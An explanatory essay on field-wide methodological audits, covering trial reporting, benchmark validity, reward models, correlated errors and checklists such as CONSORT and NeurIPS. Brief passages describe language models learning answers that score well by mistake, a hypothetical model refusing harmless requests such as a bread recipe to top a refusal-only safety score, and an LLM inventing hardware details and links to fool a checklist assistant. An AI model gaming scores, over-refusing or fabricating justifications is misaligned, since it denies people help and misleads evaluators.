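# Field-wide audits as a way to catch shared specification mistakes

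## What a field-wide audit is and what it inspects

A field-wide audit applies one fixed checklist or test to many published works in a field and counts the results. Auditors mostly examine how researchers did the work, not what they found, and count how many made the same mistake, such as copying a default setting from earlier papers or using a score that measures something other than its name suggests. Audits belong to meta-research, which Ioannidis (2018), in *Meta-research*, defines as "the study of research itself". Medical researchers run many of them, usually under other names. Mbuagbaw, Lawson and colleagues (2020), in *A tutorial on methodological studies*, prefer "methodological study" and list "methodological review", "meta-epidemiological study" and "research-on-research" as alternatives. They think a census of such studies isn't feasible because so many names are in use.

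### The parts of an audit

In a typical recent audit, *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy*, De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2025) set out to count how often anaesthesia trials report an unnecessary significance test. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance, and the first table of the paper usually compares the groups before treatment on characteristics such as age and weight. Many researchers add a significance test to this comparison, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. But in a properly randomised trial, these differences are already known to be due to chance, so the test is unnecessary. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, advises against this practice, known as the "Table 1 fallacy".

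Their body of works came from 101 anaesthesiology and pain journals. Their inclusion rule admitted randomised trials with parallel groups, in English, from 1996 onwards. Four team members screened 6,442 records by hand and kept 2,519 trials. The checklist item was a yes/no question: did the authors test baseline characteristics for significance? The coders (the people who answer the items) had to check the whole results section, not just the first table. They could not answer the question for 66 trials, because the authors gave no baseline data or merely called the groups comparable. Of the remaining 2,453 trials, the answer was yes for 1,186, or 48.3%.

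How those 66 trials are counted makes little difference. The share of all 2,519 trials that ran the tests would be 47.1% if none of the 66 had run them and 49.7% if all had. Which trials are audited matters far more. Sherry and colleagues, in *Prevalence and implications of significance testing for baseline covariate imbalance*, found the tests in 188 of 765 cancer trials, or 25%. The rate fell over time in those trials but rose in the anaesthesia trials. Even within anaesthesia, the share was 34% in the top quarter of journals and 59% in the group that combined the lower half with unranked journals. An auditor who read only the leading journals would have reported a much smaller problem, and Mbuagbaw and colleagues warn against generalising from such samples.

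An audit can also count units other than papers. De Cassai and colleagues also counted the individual comparisons, 11,516 of them, and found that authors had reported 424 (3.7%) as significant. Chance alone should give about 5%, and no reader of a single trial could have noticed the shortfall. De Cassai and colleagues suspect that some authors ran the tests and left out significant results. The shortfall could also have a more ordinary cause, since some common tests for small samples give false positives less often than their nominal 5%.

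The last part is a check on agreement between coders. If one person reads each paper, nobody can separate a feature of the paper from a quirk of the reader. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time, so auditors often report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. If chance agreement is set at 50%, the rate for two people tossing coins, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Cohen's version, which calculates chance agreement from how often each obstetrician says "abnormal", gives 0.69.

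The two versions can differ widely when a fault is rare. If one coder flags 2 papers in 100 and the other flags none, they agree on 98%, and the coin-toss kappa is 0.96, but Cohen's kappa is exactly 0. A high kappa shows only that the coders read an item the same way, and both may have misread it.

Auditors do not always take this much care. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* covers 80 meta-epidemiological studies, which examine how features of trials relate to their results. Two people independently selected the works in only half of these studies, and only 23 studies reported publishing a protocol beforehand. Auditors also lack a settled reporting guideline of their own. In 2020, Mbuagbaw and colleagues described one as under development, and *Key Features of Contemporary Pilot and Feasibility Trials*, a 2026 protocol for a study of this type, describes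 it as still in development.

### What an audit is not

Peer review deals with one manuscript at a time. Referees usually work without a fixed list and comment on whatever looks wrong to them, so a referee who shares the author's habit won't question it. De Cassai and colleagues point out that authors, reviewers and editors are the same people in different roles.

A meta-analysis also covers many works, but it pools their results. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a guideline for reporting systematic reviews, defines it as a statistical technique for combining the effect estimates of separate studies. A meta-analysis of nerve-block trials, for example, would merge their pain scores into one figure. De Cassai and colleagues did not need the pain scores for their audit. In an ordinary literature review, an author reads around a subject and interprets what others have found, without a count to support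 the interpretation. Some auditors call their work a "systematic review", which Mbuagbaw and colleagues advise against because readers will expect the answer to a clinical question.

### Benchmarks

In AI research, auditors inspect benchmarks and reward models as well as papers. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability or trait of interest), a task that stands in for the phenomenon, a metric that scores the answers, and a claim that people base on the scores.

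Their example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems that need two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The metric is exact match, so the model gets the point only if its final answer equals the stored one. The claim is that a model with a high score is good at this sort of reasoning. Some people extend the claim to logical reasoning in general, which needs more support than the scores provide. The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing its makers set out to measure.

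One of the three sample problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper has the wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Half of them have 3 sodas each, two have 4, and one has 5. How many are left? The guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 of the 36 remain. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3, gets 25, and gives 11 as the final answer. Exact match would therefore give a model full credit for answering 11 and none for answering 14.

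Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems had serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 300 of them in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They say in the text that 5% were flawed, but their table lists 26 removals, or about 9%. By then, developers had largely moved on to harder tests. The best models were scoring about 95%, so flawed problems could account for much of the gap to 100%.

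The metric also doesn't cover the steps in a solution, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by bad reasoning. The set-up around the problems also affects the score a great deal. When they trained a mid-sized model to give the final answer without writing out any steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% on the same problems with the same metric.

### Reward models

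A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models or to select from their outputs. It exists because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) count this among the greatest difficulties in bringing human preferences into language models. People can compare answers, though, so a labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests an apology with a reasonable explanation, while the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

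Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number r for each answer, and train it on many such pairs. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the model's predicted probability that a labeller would choose A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.50 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

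The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart, so a high score does not by itself mean a good answer, and both answers in a pair may be bad. A choice between two answers also doesn't record why the labeller made it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for training a language model with a reward model. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler option is to generate several answers, keep those with the best scores, and train on them. According to the textbook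 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leading models now go through many rounds of training, some of which reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, describes a shift towards reward models that write a critique before they judge. In all these methods, the language model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake.

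### Where the specification sits

The specification of a study, benchmark or reward model is the choice of definition, data, scoring rule and defaults that determines what it measures or rewards.

| | A trial of a painkiller | GSM8K | A reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as pain relief | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | What labellers take "better" to mean |
| Data | The patients | The problems and their stored answers | Prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer |
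| Scoring rule | The statistical comparison of the groups | Exact match on the final answer | The Bradley-Terry formula |
| Defaults | The 5% threshold, the usual layout of the first table | Whether the model may write out steps or use a calculator | One pass through the data, one score per answer |

The mistake about Tina's sodas is in the data, while drawing conclusions about logical reasoning from school arithmetic is a mistake about the definition. A programming slip is different because the researchers chose correctly but the code did something else.

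A shared specification mistake is a wrong choice of this kind that many works make, so comparing them with each other does not reveal it. Baseline testing in anaesthesia trials is a fairly harmless example. An author who checks earlier papers for how to lay out the first table will find the tests in about half of them.

### Four kinds of audit

Auditors look for such mistakes in four main ways. With a reporting checklist, coders check whether each paper's authors stated what they should have. Mbuagbaw and colleagues give the example of a trial without blinding, in which patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment. If the authors say so, they have reported adequately, even though the result may be biased. In a replication or reanalysis audit, researchers repeat the studies or recompute the results from the original data to see whether the findings come out the same. In a search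 for a known mistake, such as the one De Cassai and colleagues ran, auditors count how many papers contain an error that statisticians already understand. In a contamination check, auditors look for test material, or a close copy of it, in an AI model's training data.

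## Why agreement among researchers does not reveal a mistake they share

Researchers usually take agreement between separate studies as a sign that the studies are right. This is reasonable if the studies could have gone wrong in different ways. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the researchers all copied the same default or had the same wrong idea of what to measure.

### What counts as a shared specification mistake

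A choice in a specification is a mistake if it does not support the claims the authors base on it. The mistake is shared if it appears in many works in the field.

Sampling noise differs from a shared mistake because it comes from chance in which patients or test questions a study includes. It pushes some results up and others down, so averaging many studies shrinks it. A slip by one author, such as a mistyped figure, tends to produce a result that stands out from the rest. In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter similarly divides errors of physical measurement into random errors, blunders and systematic errors. Systematic errors have the same sign in every trial, as when a measuring rod has expanded without the user's knowledge.

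Researchers who share a mistake generally make it openly and in good faith, unlike a fraudster, who knowingly falsifies the record. A shared mistake also differs from an honest disagreement, in which researchers know there is a choice and defend different options. One team might define pain relief as a lower pain score and another as fewer requests for morphine, and neither is mistaken just because the other disagrees.

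Shared mistakes have three main sources. The simplest is a shared component, such as software, a dataset or a base model (a general language model that developers adapt for particular uses). *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002) gives the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge in 1912 by watching drops of oil. His result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Anyone else who used that value would have inherited the error, much as many brain-imaging researchers inherited faulty statistics from their software.

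The second source is a shared convention, such as a default setting or a customary test. People can follow the same convention without sharing any materials, as the anaesthetists who tested baseline differences did. The third is a shared definition of the target. Researchers may write their own code and collect their own data but still use the same poor definition. If everyone treats school arithmetic as a measure of logical reasoning, a new, carefully made set of arithmetic problems will repeat the mistake.

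### Why more studies do not help

Suppose that n works estimate the same quantity, and each reports

result = truth + b + own error

Suppose n studies share a mistake that shifts every result by the same amount, b. Each study also has its own error, and these errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of the n results is then the true value, plus b, plus the average of the studies' own errors. That last term has a standard deviation of σ/√n, known as the standard error. It shrinks as n grows, while b stays the same.

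If n = 25 works share a bias of b = 5 points and their independent errors have a standard deviation of σ = 4, the standard error of their average is 4/√25 = 0.8, so the average is likely to fall close to a value 5 points off. With 2,500 works, the standard error falls to 0.08, but the average is still about 5 points off.

Pooling studies that share a mistake makes the usual 95% confidence interval less reliable. The interval around a single study's estimate extends 7.8 points each way, so it would still include the true value about 76% of the time despite the mistake. The interval around the average of 25 studies extends only 1.6 points each way and would include the true value about once in 100,000 times.

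Often only part of the error is common to all the works. The correlation r between the errors of any two works measures how much. If a fresh draw of the common part, such as a different popular software package, would have shifted every result together, r is the share of the total error variance that comes from this part. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where σ now covers the common part as well. Setting this equal to the variance for independent works gives the effective number of independent works:

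effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For n = 100 and r = 0.3, the effective number of works is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Another 900 works would barely change it, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 100 works to the equivalent of about 17 independent ones.

Researchers cannot estimate r from the spread of their results, because the shared part of the error shifts every result by the same amount and does not affect the differences between them. If 100 works have a total standard deviation of 4 and r = 0.3, their results would spread around their own average with a standard deviation of about 3.3. Someone who assumed independence would then report a standard error of 0.33, when the true standard error is 2.2.

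### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. Engineers first proposed it in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The method relies on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, they will both fail on only one input in a million.

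Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program from an earlier experiment, which had already been run on several million tests.

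Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The expected number of shared failures between those two by chance was less than one.

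About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers in borderline cases with limited precision. Others considered only one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which they had corrected after the earlier experiment. The mistakes were therefore in carrying out the specification, and they bear only indirectly on shared specification mistakes. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same case, so a majority vote would have matched the gold program on all one million test cases. But a fault in the specification itself could have gone into every version, and the majority would then have agreed on the wrong answer. Knight and Leveson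 acknowledge that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, including the gold one, though they think such a fault very unlikely.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs, but they cite a report of common faults in about half of Europe's practical redundant software systems. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

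The question has come back because language models have made programs easy to write, and The Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program again. If one model writes all the versions, they share that model as a component from the start.

### Measurements that agreed on a wrong value

Henrion and Fischhoff examined how well physicists had judged their own errors by comparing older published values of physical constants and particle properties, and their stated uncertainties, with later, more accurate values. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% confidence interval, where 2% should have; in seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

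Part of the reason may be how laboratories calculate the figure after the ± sign. Youden (1961) notes in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that this figure often comes from a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating an observation with the same equipment cannot reveal an error that affects every repetition.

These percentages measure overconfidence, which a laboratory can have on its own, so the history of particular constants is better evidence that physicists shared their errors. Henrion and Fischhoff mention six pre-1973 measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found an explanation in the experiments.

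*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) traces measurements of the speed of light. In 1935, Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, based on almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Between 1937 and 1941, three measurements using a Kerr cell, an electro-optical device, gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, which is higher than his by about four times his stated uncertainty.

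In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results that six investigators had obtained using four methods. On average, the results had agreed with one another twice as well as the investigators' own error estimates implied. His explanation was that an investigator whose first results are far from the accepted value keeps searching for sources of error until the result comes close to it, and then stops. Programmers similarly look for bugs only after a surprising result, as aleph.se's *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) points out. On this account, the investigators shared a mistaken convention about when to stop checking, which could produce agreement even between instruments that had nothing in common.

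Birge offered this explanation in hindsight, and Isaac thinks Birge himself contributed to the problem. Birge had already suggested 299,776 in 1934. He also put the uncertainty of the 1935 result at only 6 by treating some of the observations as bad. Including all the observations would have raised the uncertainty to 13.3 and put the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

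The correction to the accepted speed of light came partly from radar. Carl Aslakson was working on Shoran, a US system that calculated distances from the travel time of radio signals, and found that some of its distances did not match ground surveys. He checked the equipment and the calculations, and as a last resort worked out which speed of light would best fit the surveys. He got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s. Other physicists were also getting higher values in the laboratory at about the same time.

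Some physicists now guard against Birge's stopping rule by hiding the answer from themselves. When researchers at Fermilab, a US laboratory, measured a particle called the muon, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. The researchers learned the amount only after finishing the analysis and deciding to publish.

### When everyone makes the mistake

If 60 studies use a wrong default that adds 5 points to any result and 40 do not, someone who sorts the studies by this choice will find the two averages about 5 points apart. If the studies' own errors have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8, so nobody would attribute it to chance. The difference does not show which group is right, and a majority vote would favour the wrong one, but it gives people a reason to investigate.

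However, they have to know what to sort by. In the unsorted results, the mistake only raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 4.7, which few readers would notice.

If 99 of the 100 works use the default, the comparison depends on the one that doesn't. The standard error of the difference is then about 4, so a gap of 5 could easily be luck, and the one correct work looks like an outlier. If all 100 use the default, there is nothing to compare, and researchers can find the mistake only by checking against an outside standard.

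Isaac's title comes from a story measurement scientists tell about this situation. A retired captain in Zanzibar fires a gun at noon every day, by a watch he sets from the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The gun and the clocks will always agree, but both could be an hour off, and a sundial would be enough to check.

### What an audit needs to catch a shared mistake

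The case for audits as a remedy has four premises:

1. The mistake leaves a trace in the record.
2. The audit's list has an item for it.
3. The coders recognise it when they see it.
4. The standard by which the choice is wrong comes from outside the shared practice.

If all four premises hold, the audit should flag the mistake. If each premise held for 80% of the shared mistakes that satisfied the earlier premises, an audit would catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of shared mistakes.

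The record is often incomplete. A physicist who stops looking for errors once the result seems right has no reason to write that down, and few authors list a default they never thought about. Such habits can still leave statistical traces. For example, the speed-of-light results agreed too well, and the anaesthesia trials contained too few significant baseline differences. Published code also records settings that the paper omits. Auditors can learn from a statistical trace that something is probably wrong, but usually not what it is or how large b is.

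An audit item about one known error only counts what experts already know to look for. Auditors can do better by recording choices without judging them, such as which software each paper used and how it defined the outcome. If 90% of papers turn out to depend on one package, that package is worth testing even if nobody suspects a fault. Auditors could also find items by asking researchers which parts of their work are hardest. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers this about the problem they had been given, and the answers were surprisingly similar. People in other fields may also be able to name the places where they would all be likely to go wrong.

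The coders usually come from the field under audit. Two anaesthetists who both consider baseline tests good practice might approve every trial and agree perfectly. The remedy is to ask coders only to record what was done, and leave the judgement to whoever wrote the item. De Cassai's coders only had to check whether each trial had used the tests, which they could do even if they believed the tests were useful. This is harder for definitions, because someone has to judge whether a score matches a claim, and auditors can miss the same problems as the rest of the field.

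An audit can work even though no standard is entirely outside, which is the objection to the fourth premise. True values are unknowable, a problem Grégis (2019) discusses in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, and every standard that people use in their place has errors of its own. But an audit only needs a standard whose errors have a different origin, so that b does not cancel out when someone compares the two. Aslakson's ground distances met this condition because the surveyors had not used the speed of light to measure them. Birge mostly compared laboratory results with one another, and by his own account investigators were steering towards the accepted value.

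Auditors can check a standard by asking whether it could differ from common practice in the field if that practice were wrong. CONSORT's advice against baseline tests passes this check because the argument for it depends on what random assignment means, and would hold even if every trial ran the tests. A list of "good practice" compiled from the field's leading papers would fail because it could include any mistake those papers share.

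### A hard case: a safety score that counts only refusals

A mistake can be hard to tell from a disagreement about definitions. Suppose a benchmark scores models by the percentage of 100 dangerous requests they refuse. Model A refuses every request, including one for a bread recipe, and scores 100. Model B refuses 95 of the dangerous requests, answers ordinary questions normally, and scores 95.

The test's makers might reply that they set out to measure refusals of dangerous requests and left helpfulness to other tests. They have made no mistake if that is all they claim, but they are claiming more if they present the score as a measure of safety. A model would lose no points for refusing to tell a parent what to do about a swallowed poison, even though that refusal could get someone killed.

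Some people might still define safety as refusing dangerous requests and nothing else. An auditor could ask them whether they regard A as the safer model. If they do, the auditor should record a disagreement about the definition. If they do not, the score is wrong by their own standard. If most benchmarks count only refusals, they will tend to rank A as safer than B, so comparing benchmarks will not expose the problem. The auditor could add two questions to the checklist: what do the authors claim a high score means, and could a model get full marks without fitting that description?

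## Reporting checklists

A reporting checklist is a list of facts that authors should include in a paper. Auditors use it to assess published papers, but authors can also work through it as they write, and journals can ask for a completed copy. A paper passes if it reports the authors' choices, whether or not those choices were right.

### What CONSORT requires

Medical researchers and editors first published CONSORT in 1996, because papers on randomised trials often did not make clear how the researchers had run the trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a checklist of 30 items that roughly follow the order of a paper, from the title to the limitations.

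Item 14 covers outcomes, the things a trial measures to see whether the treatment works. Authors must name the primary outcome, on which the main conclusion depends, and any secondary outcomes, as chosen before the trial began. For each, they must give the variable (such as systolic blood pressure), the form of the result (such as change from baseline), how they combined patients' results (such as a median) and the time point. Under item 10, they must declare any outcomes they added later and explain why.

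The 2025 revision added seven items, rewrote three and deleted one. Authors must now say how they assessed harms, how they handled missing data, and where others can get the trial's data and code. Hopewell and colleagues chose the changes after a survey that began with 317 participants, mostly statisticians and other methodologists, and a meeting of 30 experts.

CONSORT's developers warn that it is not meant for assessing a trial's quality. For example, item 25 requires a table of the patients' characteristics at baseline, and authors still satisfy the item as worded if they add the baseline significance tests that CONSORT's wider guidance advises against.

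### One trial, two reports

Suppose researchers test a new painkiller after knee surgery. They record pain on two scales at five times, which gives ten possible comparisons between the groups. Here is how a coder might mark two reports of this trial.

| CONSORT item | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| 14: outcomes | "Less pain after surgery" (fail) | Mean change in pain at rest, on a 0–10 scale, 24 hours after surgery (pass) |
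| 20a: who was blinded | "Double-blind" (fail) | Patients, nurses and analysts (pass) |
| 21c: missing data | Not mentioned (fail) | Each gap filled with the patient's last recorded score (pass) |

The failure on item 14 matters because the first report could have presented whichever comparison looked best. If the drug did nothing and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Scores from the same patients are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

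The second report passes all three items. But suppose it concludes that the drug gets patients walking sooner, when these patients stay in bed because of pain on movement, which the drug doesn't relieve. The outcome would be clearly stated but the wrong one to support that conclusion. The report's treatment of missing data is also doubtful, and statisticians have long criticised the method because it assumes that a patient's pain stayed the same after the last reading.

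A strict coder could object under item 29, which requires an interpretation consistent with the results. But the coder would have to know that pain at rest is a poor guide to walking, which is unlikely if every trial in the field uses pain at rest for that purpose.

### Evidence that checklists improve reporting

The largest body of evidence on CONSORT is a Cochrane review, which Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarise in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. They collected 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and mainly compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not, on 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the measures, and the difference was significant at the 1% level for five of those.

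Of the items that differed significantly, allocation concealment (hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients) showed the biggest difference. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. For example, if 30% of trials in other journals did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would. The description of outcomes was not among the five items that differed significantly.

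None of these evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have more careful authors or stricter editors, and reporting may have been improving anyway. Endorsement could mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors. Three of the review's authors lead CONSORT, though they openly acknowledge these weaknesses.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal research. The researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal told authors in one group to complete the checklist and give the page where they had covered each item, and it handled the other group as usual. Authors, editors and referees did not know about the experiment. Two trained assessors then scored each of the 672 accepted papers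 without knowing which group it belonged to.

No paper in either group complied fully, but full compliance was a very demanding standard because ARRIVE has 38 subitems. Even if a paper had an independent 95% chance of satisfying each one, only about 14% of papers would satisfy them all. The results for subitems are more informative and nearly as discouraging. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the relevant subitems without the request and 39.5% with it. The request significantly improved reporting on only one subitem, how the animals were kept, including their food, light and temperature. Without the request, 52% of papers described this, compared with 74% with it. Fewer than 5% of papers in either group defined their primary and secondary outcomes.

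Some smaller gains may have been real. The share of papers that reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, but Hair and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. Reporting of blinded assessment was about 19% in both groups.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and Hair and colleagues think this may be why the request did so little. They cite ten Nature journals where reporting improved relative to other journals after authors had to complete a different checklist. They also suggest shorter lists, partly because their own assessors disagreed so much on some questions. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but slightly below zero on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test.

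### Comparing reports with plans

A coder who reads only the paper can't tell whether the stated primary outcome is the one the researchers originally planned. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked this in *COMPare*, an audit of all 67 trials published over six weeks in 2015 by five leading medical journals, all on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals. The team compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial or, if that was unavailable, with the trial's entry in a public registry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

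Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent a correction letter to the journal about each trial. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* together received seven and published them all, at least online. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 of its letters, and *JAMA* rejected all 11.

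Some of the editors' explanations were weak. Both journals that rejected every letter said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, although authors routinely found room for unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry, a comparison that took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. It also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT.

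The *Annals* editors had a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them. Both points are sound. Readers need to know about a switch because it may have been made to get a significant result. But this kind of audit checks only whether authors kept to their plan or declared their changes, so researchers who plan to measure the wrong thing and faithfully report it will get a perfect score.

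The audit's own coding seems to have been accurate. The team published every coding sheet, and feedback exposed two errors among 756 discrepancies. There could be others that nobody noticed, but editors and authors had strong reason to look for them.

### Checklists in machine learning

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. The 2024 version had 15 questions on topics such as error bars, training details, computing resources and access to code. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Organisers reject any submission without the checklist, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, according to the conference's instructions, which appear in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on email agents.

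None of the 15 questions directly addresses whether a test measures what its name suggests. The closest is the first, which asks whether the claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope. An author who believes that school arithmetic measures logical reasoning could honestly answer yes.

More authors shared their code after NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) report in *REFORMS* that the share of papers with code and data rose from about half in 2018 to over 75%. The checklist was part of a wider reproducibility programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the increase. The higher figure also seems to describe the final versions of accepted papers. In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge report that 74.4% of those provided code, compared with only 38.8% of papers at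 submission, according to the authors' own answers. Reviewers put the share at submission at 27.7%. If the reviewers were right, more than a quarter of the authors who said they had provided code at submission had not.

Magnusson and colleagues also analysed 10,405 checklists from conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors had simply ticked every box.

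More recent evidence comes from EMNLP 2025, another language-processing conference, which published the checklists of its accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* In the main track, about 45% of the justifications for a "no" answer were empty or at most ten words long. Length is a crude measure, as they acknowledge, because a short justification can be adequate. Contradictions are harder to excuse. In 281 of 1,809 checklists, or 15.5%, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it, for example by saying that they had used no datasets, code or models and then that they had documented them. (The abstract gives a lower figure, 6%.)

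Software could do some of the checking. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe offering NeurIPS 2024 authors an assistant, built on GPT-4, that compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors made 234 submissions to it, and about 70% of the 63 who completed surveys both before and after using it found it useful. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said the assistant was too strict.

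Every submission received a "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. Flags that common do little to separate careful papers from careless ones, and Goldberg and colleagues did not measure what share of the flags were correct.

They also tested whether authors could fool the assistant. A second language model rewrote the justifications over three attempts, without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications included made-up details, such as a description of hardware that was not in the paper and a placeholder link to a code repository, and the assistant gave these full marks. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and an agent could now open the link and try to run the code, but that would mean checking the work itself, which a checklist doesn't require.

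REFORMS, a 32-item checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, is meant to make authors defend their choices. It is for studies in any science that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence. Authors must justify their choice of metric, explain why their data represent the population they make claims about, and show that information from the test data did not leak into training. They must also define the outcome the model predicts and should note where it differs from the concept it is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of using school grades to measure academic performance.

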